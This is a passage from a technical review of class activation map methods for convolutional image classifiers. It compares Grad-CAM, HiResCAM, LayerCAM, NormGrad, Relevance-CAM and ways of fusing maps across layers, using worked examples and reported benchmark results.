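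Another experiment varied the order of operations in single layers of VGG-16. When the signed channels were combined before rescaling, the bias map of the last convolutional layer was no better than a borrowed map. Rescaling each channel first, as FullGrad does, improved the bias maps, most of all in this layer. Algebraically, rescaling first also cancels the biases, so the bias maps improved when they became plain gradient maps of the hidden layers. The order made little difference for activation maps.

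The comparison between FullGrad and DeepMaps therefore mostly tests the effect of multiplying hidden gradients by activations, although the two methods also weight the layers differently. It supports using activations in VGG-16, but it cannot isolate a contribution from the biases, because they contribute almost nothing to the published FullGrad. Mehri and colleagues' FullGrad+ lost almost nothing on a vision transformer when its bias terms were removed, which also suggests that the biases add little.

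In ResNet-50, where batch normalization supplies all the biases that FullGrad uses, no method was clearly best. DeepMaps did best on most tests that removed important pixels first. FullGrad allowed more unimportant pixels to be removed than any other method, but not significantly more than Grad-CAM. When important pixels were removed first with the borrowed-map control, Grad-CAM beat DeepMaps on 51.1 percent of the images, which is close to a tie even though the p-value was below 0.04.

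DeepMaps reached this level with activations from 17 places in the network, while FullGrad needed the biases of 53 layers. Both produced a chequered pattern, stronger in FullGrad, that was absent from Grad-CAM's maps of the last layer. Grabska-Barwińska's earlier result for the top two layers suggests that limiting DeepMaps to the top layers might remove the pattern, but the follow-up left the choice of layers to future work.

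## Class-specific maps from early layers

Unlike DeepMaps, Grad-CAM averages the gradient. The averaging makes little difference at the last convolutional layer of many networks, but Grad-CAM works poorly in earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse in shallower layers of VGG-16. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, measured the decline on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. They turned Grad-CAM maps from each VGG-16 block into object masks and computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area the mask and the object share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

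| Block of VGG-16 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU of Grad-CAM (percent) | 10.1 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 25.3 |

Adding the maps from blocks 1 to 4 to the map from block 5 would increase the resolution but also introduce a lot of error. Several groups have therefore looked for formulas that produce class-specific maps from early layers.

### Why averaging removes the class

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) points out that because Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights at every position, its map can distinguish two objects only if their activations differ. In the last layers they usually do, because some channels respond to cats and others to dogs. In an early layer, a channel that responds to fur responds to both animals. The gradient in that layer still varies by position and carries class information back from the later layers, but Grad-CAM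 discards this variation by averaging the gradient over positions.

A feature map with four cells is enough to show the effect. Suppose the image has a dog at the upper left and a cat at the lower right, and the class to explain is "cat". The activations $A$ and the gradients $g$ of the class score are

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

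Grad-CAM's weight for this channel is $(-1+0+0+1)/4 = 0$, so the channel contributes nothing to the map. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position gives −4 at the dog and +4 at the cat. LayerCAM, which ignores negative gradients, keeps only the +4.

The weight is zero here because the two gradients cancel, but Grad-CAM would fail with other numbers too. If the gradient at the cat were 2, the weight would be 0.25, and both animals would get a value of 1.

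Rebuffi and colleagues support their account by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy rose with depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so early activations contain less usable information about the class. They also ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, where Grad-CAM scored lower at most layers of ResNet-50 than the 69.6 percent achieved by always pointing at the centre of the photograph.

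### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

The simplest remedy is to leave out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient and then add up the channels. With $g_{k,ij}$ for the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation $A^k_{ij}$, their map is

$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

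HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is the same quantity that DeepMaps computes in each layer. Grad-CAM multiplies a channel's whole feature map by a single weight, so it either keeps all the signs in the map or reverses them all. Because HiResCAM weights each position separately, it can raise one part of a feature map and reverse the sign of another.

If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score is the sum of these products plus a bias, so each value before the final ReLU is exactly the amount its position adds to the score. Draelos and Carin do not guarantee this for earlier layers, or for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In those cases the product is a first-order estimate, with the same weaknesses as gradient times input at the pixels.

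Draelos and Carin tested HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer. Using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, they report a distance of zero between the HiResCAM map and the locations that the network used. But they define those locations by the same product as the map, so the distance is zero by definition. Grad-CAM's maps were slightly better for segmenting objects, with an overall mIoU of 31.8 percent on the ResNet variant, compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object can't measure whether an explanation is correct, since a network may recognize a train by its tracks. On chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

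*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports almost identical maps from the two methods at the last layer of MobileNetV2, and attributes this to the small 7 by 7 grid. A more likely reason is that MobileNetV2 normally averages each final feature map, so every position in a channel has the same gradient, whatever the grid size. The paper predicts larger differences at intermediate layers but does not test this.

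LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also keeps the local gradient but sets negative gradients to zero before the multiplication:

$$L^{\text{LayerCAM}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{k,ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The outer ReLU has no effect when the activations themselves come from a ReLU, because they are never negative. Jiang and colleagues designed the formula to give reliable maps at several depths, which they merge into one. At the last block of VGG-16, Dong and colleagues measured an mIoU of 26.1 percent for LayerCAM, barely above Grad-CAM's 25.3. The local weights matter little there because the activations already separate the classes.

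The two formulas differ in whether channels can cancel each other out. Suppose two channels are active at one position and their products of gradient and activation are −10 and +1. HiResCAM sums them to get −9, which its final ReLU sets to zero. LayerCAM drops the −10 and gives the position a value of 1.

### NormGrad

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, start from a different question, namely how much each position of an image would contribute to a training step. Consider a convolution with filters one cell wide and a weight matrix $W$. At position $u$, let $x_u$ be the vector of input activations and $g_u$ the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the outputs. All positions share $W$, so its gradient is a sum over positions:

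$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_u g_u x_u^\top$$

Each position supplies one matrix to this sum. NormGrad measures the size of that matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the product of the lengths of the two vectors:

$$m_u = \lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert$$

To apply the formula anywhere in the network, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine an extra layer at the chosen point that passes its input on unchanged, and ask how training would alter its weights. For real convolutional layers, the average correlations between maps made with and without the imagined layer ranged from 94 to 99 percent.

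The 2020 paper extends the idea to a framework with two steps. The extraction step computes what each position contributes to the gradient of the imagined layer's parameters, and the aggregation step turns that contribution into one number. Several known methods result from different choices:

| Imagined layer | Contribution of a position | Aggregation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a bias to each channel | $g_u$ | Largest absolute value | Gradient map |
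| Multiplies each channel by a factor | $g_u\odot x_u$ | Sum | Gradient times activation |
| Multiplies each channel by a factor | $g_u\odot x_u$ | Set negative entries to zero, take the length | Selective NormGrad |
| Convolution one cell wide | $g_ux_u^\top$ | Size of the matrix | NormGrad |

Grad-CAM fits this scheme only when average pooling follows the layer, because otherwise its value at one position depends on the gradients at all the others. With average pooling, it equals NormGrad multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $g_u$ and $x_u$, with negative cosines set to zero. NormGrad omits this factor, so it highlights every position that would affect training, whether it supports the class or opposes it. In the example with four cells, NormGrad gives both the dog and the cat a value of 4, while selective NormGrad and LayerCAM give the dog 0 and the cat 4. With several channels,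 the last two methods differ slightly. For positive products of 3 and 4, LayerCAM takes their sum, 7, while selective NormGrad takes the length of the vector they form, 5.

Rebuffi and colleagues show maps from five depths of VGG-16, in which gradient times activation and both forms of NormGrad remain usable throughout. In the pointing game, however, gradient times activation and selective NormGrad still did best at the last convolutional stage. NormGrad did best one stage earlier but scored lower. On the difficult PASCAL VOC images, which contain several classes and show the target object small, the best single layer of ResNet-50 gave these results:

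| Method | Hits (percent) | Best stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 4 (last) |
| Gradient times activation | 81.9 | 4 (last) |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0 | 4 (last) |
| NormGrad | 72.2 | 3 |

The pointing game scores a map only by its highest point, so the finer outlines that an early layer can provide do not affect the score. On this test, the remedies make early layers usable but not better than the last layer. Rebuffi and colleagues then combined the layers, which improved several of the methods.

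Rebuffi and colleagues also measured class sensitivity directly by comparing VGG-16's maps for the most and least likely classes in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The least likely class is almost certainly absent from the photograph, so the two maps should be unrelated. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two classes at every layer. Gradient times activation and Grad-CAM produced negatively correlated maps, so the map for the absent class was partly an inverted copy of the other. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to opposed weights that the network has learned for the two classes.

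Their remedy, meta-saliency, takes a small training step towards the target class and computes the map from the slightly altered network:

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\epsilon$ for a small constant. The step requires one more forward and backward pass, and it brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods. The resulting map describes a network slightly different from the one actually used.

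### Shattered gradients

HiResCAM, LayerCAM and NormGrad all rely on the gradient at individual positions, and in early layers that gradient is noisy. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), which named this effect, describes how the gradients at two similar inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper, until they resemble white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

A small ReLU network can show how this happens while the output itself stays smooth. The function

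$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes on to 1. Three such layers in a row compute $T(T(T(x)))$. For inputs of 0.12 and 0.13, this network gives the same output, 0.96. But its slope is +8 at the first input and −8 at the second, because one ReLU has switched on in between. With ten layers the slope is 1,024 or −1,024, and it changes sign 1,023 times between 0 and 1.

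Trained classifiers are less extreme, but the same switching of ReLUs makes their gradient maps grainy, both at the input and in early layers. Two neighbouring units in an early layer may respond to nearly the same patch of fur and still have very different gradients. Gradients are more regular near the end of the network, where few ReLUs remain before the output.

How noisy the gradients are also depends on the architecture. In the 2017 experiments, the gradients of a 50-layer network without shortcut connections were indistinguishable from white noise, while those of a 50-layer ResNet still had some structure. In ResNets with batch normalization, the correlation between gradients falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

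Averaging over positions can therefore cancel some of the noise, an advantage that isn't visible in the four-cell example. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as a trade-off of this kind. Cai treats each position of a layer as a player in a cooperative game whose total payoff is the network's output. The Shapley value of a position is the average amount it adds to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. Under a first-order Taylor approximation of the network, this value equals the HiResCAM product before the final ReLU. But the product also contains any noise in the local gradients. Grad-CAM departs from the Shapley values and depends more on the activations, which Cai considers more reliable.

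Noise also affects LayerCAM differently from HiResCAM. Suppose a position has 64 active channels, each with an activation of 1, and the gradients are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In HiResCAM's signed sum, positive and negative noise largely cancel, so the total is typically about 8 above or below zero. LayerCAM discards the negative gradients, so nothing cancels and the total averages 25.5. Where the activations are twice as strong, it averages 51. Under these assumptions, a LayerCAM map of pure noise looks like a map of activation strength, which in an early layer mostly means edges and texture. Real gradients are not pure noise, but this suggests why an early LayerCAM map can look detailed without being very specific to the class.

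### Relevance-CAM

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM's single weight per channel but replace the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation. Under the rule that they use for passing the score back, each unit divides the amount it receives, its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

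Here $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$, and $w^+_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$, or zero if that weight is negative. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contribute 1, 3 and −2, they receive 1.5, 4.5 and 0. The total relevance always stays the same. The shares also change gradually with the activations, whereas a gradient can jump when a single ReLU switches on or off.

On its own, this rule produces similar maps for different classes. Lee and colleagues therefore use a contrastive version, which gives the target class a starting relevance equal to its score $S_t$, and gives each of the other $N-1$ classes $-S_t/(N-1)$. With 1,000 classes and a score of 20, every other class starts at about −0.02. A channel then gets a positive weight if it supports the target class more than it supports the average of the others. The map at a given layer is

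$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} R_{k,ij}.$$

To test Relevance-CAM, Lee and colleagues chose 2,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the class. A small drop means the map found the important half. They compared Relevance-CAM with Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and Score-CAM. Instead of using gradients, Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and derives that channel's weight from the network's output.

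| Average drop (percent) | ResNet-50, stage 2 | ResNet-50, stage 4 | VGG-16, block 3 | VGG-16, block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.2 | 22.0 | 86.8 | 23.0 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

The four methods perform almost equally at the last layer, but Relevance-CAM leads at the early layers, by a wide margin in ResNet-50 and a narrow one in VGG-16. In ResNet-50, its intersection over union with boxes around the objects changes little with depth, from 0.30 at stage 1 to 0.34 at stage 4, while Grad-CAM's rises from 0.12 to 0.34. The comparison omits LayerCAM and HiResCAM, so it does not show whether relevance weights are better than local gradients.

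These results complicate the explanation that Rebuffi and colleagues give for Grad-CAM's failure. Relevance-CAM also uses one weight per channel, so in the four-cell example it would give the dog and the cat equal values. If early activations did not distinguish between classes, no set of channel weights could produce a good map. Lee and colleagues make this argument and conclude that even the early layers of ResNet-50 contain channels that respond to particular classes. They attribute Grad-CAM's failure to noisy gradients, which select the wrong channels. For a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, Grad-CAM's weights at stage 3 were spread over many channels, and its top three channels missed the fish. The relevance weights were largest for a few channels that did mark it. Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM at stage 2 also suggests that poor channel weights are part of the problem.

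Which account fits better probably depends on the network. The grid is 28 by 28 after both stage 2 of ResNet-50 and block 3 of VGG-16, but by then the image has passed through 22 convolutional layers in ResNet-50 and only seven in VGG-16. VGG-16 therefore has far fewer layers in which to form class-specific channels, and even the relevance weights helped little there. The ResNet-50 illustrations also need some caution. One separates a zebra from an elephant at stage 1, but a channel that responds to stripes could do this without representing zebras.

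### Gradient truncation

Dong and colleagues propose a simpler way to reduce the noise. They assume that large positive gradients are the most informative, and set all others to zero before computing the map. The threshold $\delta$ is a percentile of the positive gradients in each feature map. Setting $\delta = 0$ keeps all of them, while $\delta = 20$ removes the smallest fifth. The rule works with any method that uses gradients as weights.

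In Grad-CAM, truncation changes only the average. In the four-cell example, the channel's weight rises from 0 to 0.25 because the −1 no longer cancels the +1. The channel reappears in the map, but the dog and the cat both get a value of 1. Truncation can thus recover a channel that averaging had removed, but it can't separate two objects within that channel.

At the last block of VGG-16, truncation with $\delta = 0$ raised Grad-CAM's mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 25.3 to 26.2 percent. Dong and colleagues tested truncation in early layers only in sums over all five blocks. The sum scored 21.6 percent without truncation, 26.9 with $\delta = 0$ and 28.3 with $\delta = 20$. The gain comes from the truncation because the layers were the same each time, but the figures don't show how much each block improved. Truncation did not improve FullGrad, which went from 28.2 to 28.1 percent.

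The benefit was larger on KSDD2, a set of photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, where raising $\delta$ from 0 to 20 increased the truncated Grad-CAM sum from 33.0 to 35.4 percent. For Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and FullGrad, the score rose with the threshold, then fell when truncation began to remove parts of the defect. On both datasets, maps score higher when they match the outline of an object. Such maps are useful for segmentation but do not necessarily identify the pixels that the network used.

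### Tests from 2026

A fairer test of early layers needs images whose important pixels are known. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, generated such images by placing one of six geometric shapes on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so only the shape identifies the class, and the four networks tested reached about 99 percent accuracy. The researchers applied LayerCAM and four related methods at the end of each network's shallowest stage and compared each map with the true outline of the shape.

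They used the comparison to find out which evaluation measures are reliable. The version of average drop that multiplies the image by the map had the weakest correlation with the true quality of a map. A map that marks the entire image gets a perfect score on this measure. Lee and colleagues avoided that flaw by always keeping half of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues describe LayerCAM as better localized in shallow layers than standard methods, but still find shallow maps noisy and less specific to the class. Their method uses deeper maps to clean up the shallow ones.

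*DD-CAM* (2026) compared LayerCAM at the final layer with a method that searches for a minimal set of units that preserves the network's decision. In networks with several layers after the last convolution, LayerCAM's maps were slightly more compact than the other method's, but keeping only the regions they marked lowered the class probability more. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) is more favourable to LayerCAM, citing a test on VGG-16 in which it did well both when the most important pixels were removed first and when they were restored first.

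### What discarding negative gradients costs

LayerCAM and gradient truncation both assume that negative gradients are noise or concern other classes. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) made an early argument for this in *Grad-CAM++*. Their method computes its channel weights from positive gradients only. When they included negative gradients, the average drop on PASCAL VOC was 32.4 percent, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.5 percent. But Grad-CAM also includes negative gradients in its average, so the experiment shows that the Grad-CAM++ formula works badly with them, not that they are harmful in general.

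Removing negative totals after the sum is different from removing negative gradients before it, and the evidence for removing negative totals is stronger. Selvaraju and colleagues found that leaving out Grad-CAM's final ReLU raised the localization error by 15.3 percent. When they instead took the absolute value of every derivative, which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it, the error fell by 1.5 percent. They caution that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so marking the wrong object adds little to the error measured on them.

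Researchers disagree about what a negative gradient means. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) finds three interpretations in the literature: that it is unrelated to the target class, that its meaning depends on the data, and that it forms around important features and complements the positive gradient. The paper treats the size of a gradient as important regardless of its sign.

Photographs can contain evidence against a class. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), removing the regions of ImageNet images that the method's maps marked as negative made the classifier more confident in its top class. Ancona and colleagues likewise found that the assumption that all evidence is positive did not hold on their tasks. The propagation rule in Relevance-CAM rests on the same assumption.

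Ignoring evidence against a class can produce a map for a class that isn't there. Cai asks for an explanation of "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network ranks the orchid as the least likely class for this photograph, so a good map should not mark the animals. But a few channels with positive weights for the orchid may be active on the dog, and LayerCAM adds them up while leaving out the much stronger channels that count against the orchid. Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 then makes this weak support look strong. Cai criticizes LayerCAM and similar methods for conflating finding objects with explaining a decision.

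Discarding negative gradients can also hide support for a class, because a network can support a class by weakening a signal that opposes it. In the earlier network that computes $y = x$ through the hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(10-x)$, the gradient at that unit is −1. LayerCAM therefore gives the unit a value of zero for every input, although the output depends only on that unit.

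## Adding and weighting maps from several layers

Combining usable maps from several layers into one requires scaling the maps, weighting each layer and choosing an operation to join them. Any of these choices can change how the pixels rank, even when the original layer maps stay the same.

### Two pixels and four operations

Suppose a coarse layer gives pixel A a score of 0.8 and a fine layer gives it 0.1, while pixel B gets 0.5 from both. Four common operations produce these results:

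| Operation | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.25 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |

A ranks first under the maximum because one high score is enough. Under the mean, a high score can make up for a low one, but A's 0.8 isn't high enough to put it ahead of B. The product favors agreement between the layers, and a zero in either layer makes the result zero. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks pixels in the same order but keeps the values on their original scale. B's score is 3.1 times A's under the product and 1.8 times under the geometric mean. This difference matters when a program cuts off the map at a fixed value.

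Layer weights can reverse the order of A and B. If the coarse layer has weight $w$ and the fine layer has $1-w$, A's weighted mean is $0.1+0.7w$, which exceeds B's 0.5 when $w$ is above 0.57. A's weighted geometric mean is $0.8^w\,0.1^{1-w}$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $w$ is above 0.77.

Scale has a similar effect. If all the values in the fine map were ten times smaller, A's mean would be 0.405 and B's 0.275, so A would rank first. Both products would shrink by a factor of ten, so their order would not change. In a sum or a maximum, a layer with large values can therefore dominate without any explicit weight. Products avoid this problem, but rescaling a map by subtracting its minimum gives the lowest-scoring pixel a product of zero, however high it scored in the other layers.

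### Layer weights in the pointing game

Rebuffi and colleagues compared sums with products for nine methods, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16. With $m_j$ for the map of layer $j$ and $\gamma_j$ for its weight, the two combinations are

$$M_{\text{sum}} = \sum_j \gamma_j m_j, \qquad M_{\text{product}} = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}.$$

The weights add up to one, so these are a weighted mean and a weighted geometric mean. Fractional powers require non-negative values, so a program has to remove the negative part of a signed map before it can use the product. Rebuffi and colleagues tried four ways of setting the weights:

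- **Uniform:** every layer counts equally.
- **Linear:** the weight grows in proportion to the layer's depth.
- **Feature spread:** the weight measures how much the layer's average activations vary across images drawn from all classes.
- **Classification accuracy:** the weight is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations.

The accuracy weights are learned from data, but they are the same for every image and every class. None of the four schemes uses the saliency maps themselves to set the weights.

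The test was the pointing game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, with a tolerance of 15 pixels around the object. The table compares the percentage of hits on the difficult images for each method's best single layer and its best combination of layers.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
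| Gradient times activation | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| NormGrad | 72.2 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 67.9 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 51.6 |

Of the nine methods, only gradient times activation and selective NormGrad improved on both networks for both the difficult images and the full set. The gains were smaller on the full set, where gradient times activation rose from 90.2 to 91.2 percent on ResNet-50 and from 86.4 to 86.9 percent on VGG-16.

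The "best combination" is the best of eight, chosen on the same images that produced the score, so it is somewhat optimistic. The same is true of the best single layer. A breakdown by scheme shows how much the choice matters. These are the changes for gradient times activation on the difficult images, in percentage points:

| Weights | ResNet-50, sum | ResNet-50, product | VGG-16, sum | VGG-16, product |
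|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Linear | +0.7 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| Uniform | +1.3 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Feature spread | +1.7 | +1.8 | −7.2 | −6.8 |

Accuracy weights and linear weights improved both successful methods on both networks and both sets of images, whether the program added or multiplied the maps. Choosing either scheme in advance would therefore also have produced a gain. Uniform weights helped on ResNet-50 but lowered the score of selective NormGrad on VGG-16 by up to 2.6 points.

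Feature spread failed on VGG-16 because it depends on the absolute size of the activations. The activations in the last two layers separate the classes best, but they differ less from image to image in absolute terms, so the scheme gives these layers too little weight.

The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between adding and multiplying the maps. For the two successful methods, multiplying did better than adding in all eight comparisons with accuracy weights, but in only three of the eight with linear weights.

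Grad-CAM lost 6.2 points on VGG-16 even with the best of the eight combinations. Its averaged gradients produce poor maps in early layers, and no scheme gave those layers a weight low enough to prevent this loss. On ResNet-50, combining layers made almost no difference to Grad-CAM.

### Maximum fusion and LayerCAM

Jiang and colleagues tested LayerCAM's merged map on object localization and segmentation, and also used it to find defects. In segmentation, a classifier's maps can replace hand-drawn outlines as training data.

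Later papers differ on how LayerCAM merges its maps. *Combi-CAM* (Faget, Lisani and Colom, 2026) describes an element-wise maximum, while *Integrative CAM* (Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an average over all layers. The two-pixel example shows that these operations can rank pixels differently, so results for "LayerCAM" are comparable only if the papers merged the maps in the same way.

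Taking the maximum across layers preserves a thin detail that only one layer detects, but it also preserves every layer's errors. If each of five layers gave a background pixel a high value 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the maximum would be high 41 percent of the time. Errors in neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with each added layer.

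Taking the maximum also discards any layer whose values are much lower than the rest, so shallow maps may need scaling first. One option is to divide each map by its own highest value and pass the result through a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, such as $\tanh(2v)$. This raises 0.2 to 0.38 and 0.5 to 0.76, while 1 becomes 0.96. The scaling preserves the ranking within each layer and can make its middling values large enough to affect the maximum, but it boosts weak noise as much as weak evidence.

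LayerCAM's fusion has also been applied to brain scans. Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to estimate a person's age from scans showing how closely activity in each part of the brain followed activity in the hippocampus. The average error was 7.3 years for 708 people aged 36 to 90. Sun and colleagues extended LayerCAM to three dimensions and fused the maps from all five convolutional layers into one map per person.

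The fused maps highlighted regions such as the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Some areas with strong connections to the hippocampus received low values, so the maps did not simply copy the input. The maps also marked regions that a linear regression on age had missed. Neither comparison isolates the effect of fusing the layers.

The network outputs an age rather than a class score, so if the adaptation keeps LayerCAM's restriction to positive gradients, the map shows what raised the estimated age and omits what lowered it.

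### An unweighted sum of Grad-CAM maps

Combi-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map from each of several layers to the size of the image and adds them up:

$$L^c = \sum_{l} \mathrm{enlarge}\big(L^{l,c}\big)$$

Faget and colleagues applied it to an EfficientNet-B4 that estimates where a photograph was taken. The network has 32 blocks of layers, and they used the last convolutional layer of each block.

For an aerial view of Paris, the maps highlighted the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onward. Values were highest in blocks 22 to 29 and much lower in the last block. Faget and colleagues conclude that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block does.

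That conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the values. The blocks work in sequence, so anything block 22 detects has to pass through the last block to reach the output. The values also depend on the size of the grid. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times activation adds up to the class score in every layer. With a score of 20, the average value per position is 0.10 on a 14 by 14 grid but only 0.0004 on a 224 by 224 grid. Grad-CAM maps don't have exactly this total, because they use averaged gradients, but grid size probably affects them in the same way. EfficientNet-B4 shrinks its grid for the last time at block 22, so a jump there is unsurprising.

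This scaling may also keep Combi-CAM's shallow maps from degrading its result. Layers with fine grids tend to contribute much lower values per pixel, so the 32 blocks don't have equal influence on a plain sum. The resulting map may depend mostly on about ten deep blocks.

Faget and colleagues present example images but no numerical test. In one example, the network was given a photograph of an Eiffel Tower replica in Madrid and located it in Paris. The Combi-CAM map concentrated on the tower, which suggested that the network had ignored the surroundings. For a replica in Las Vegas, which the network located correctly, the map also marked the surroundings.

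Faget and colleagues prefer Combi-CAM to LayerCAM because it marks more of the regions they consider meaningful. Human judgment of what is meaningful is a weak standard here, since they also note that background buildings and vegetation distinguish the replicas from the original. Covering the tower in the Madrid photograph and running the network again would test the explanation directly.

### Weights computed for each image

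Integrative CAM calculates new layer weights for every image, in five steps:

1. It makes several altered copies of the image by adding noise and masking random pixels.
2. For each copy and each layer, it computes a number from the gradient of the output and the layer's gradient times activation.
3. It takes a weighted total of these numbers over the copies, which gives each layer a score.
4. It ranks the layers by score and keeps the top ones until they hold 95 percent of the total.
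5. It divides the remaining scores by their sum to obtain the layer weights.

For example, if four layers score 50, 30, 16 and 4, the first three hold 96 percent of the total. The method drops the fourth layer and weights the others 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17.

The third step favours copies that differ moderately from the original in structure but leave the class probabilities nearly unchanged. The layer weights therefore reflect how the network behaves on variations of the image as well as on the image itself. The method needs more computation than Grad-CAM because the network has to process each copy, and an illustration in the paper uses eight copies.

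Within each layer, Integrative CAM multiplies an activation by its own gradient, as LayerCAM does, and by a factor $\alpha$ from Grad-CAM++. This factor contains second and third derivatives, which are awkward to compute. Singh and colleagues simplify them by assuming that the class score $S$ is linear in the activation. If the output is $Y=f(S)$ and $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of $S$ with respect to the activation $A_{ij}$, then

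$$\frac{\partial^n Y}{\partial A_{ij}^n} = f^{(n)}(S)\,g_{ij}^{\,n},$$

and the factor becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{2+\dfrac{f'''(S)}{f''(S)}\;g_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}}.$$

Grad-CAM++ uses the exponential function for $f$, so the ratio of derivatives is 1. Integrative CAM uses the softmax, for which the ratio depends on the class probability $p$:

$$\frac{f'''}{f''} = \frac{1-6p+6p^2}{1-2p}$$

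The denominator is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the ratio jumps there from large negative to large positive values. If $g_{ij}\sum A_{ab}$ equals 1, $\alpha$ is −0.35 at a probability of 0.45 and +0.15 at 0.55. An implementation has to guard against this jump, because otherwise the same activation would count against the class in one case and for it in the other, although the network's confidence had hardly changed.

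Integrative CAM also adds a bias term to each layer map, equal to the output minus the weighted activations. If the weights were plain gradients, this term would equal the biases of all the later layers, as in the layer-by-layer decomposition that Grabska-Barwińska used. Because Integrative CAM's weights include additional factors, the term does not exactly equal those biases.

Singh and colleagues offer two versions of the term. The spatial version adds a value that can vary by position, while the channel version adds the same value everywhere in the layer map and so cannot change the ranking of the pixels. The channel version has an effect only if a later step, such as a ReLU, depends on the absolute level of the map.

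Singh and colleagues compared the versions by asking 10 people to judge maps of 50 ImageNet photographs. The channel version received 67.6 percent of the points and the spatial version 32.4 percent. The survey did not include a version without the bias, so the result could mean only that the spatial term made the maps worse.

Another 10 people compared the method with three others on the same photographs and chose the map that best represented the target object. Random choices would give each method about 25 percent of the votes.

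| Method | Share of points (percent) |
|---|---|
| Integrative CAM | 48.8 |
| LayerCAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.9 |

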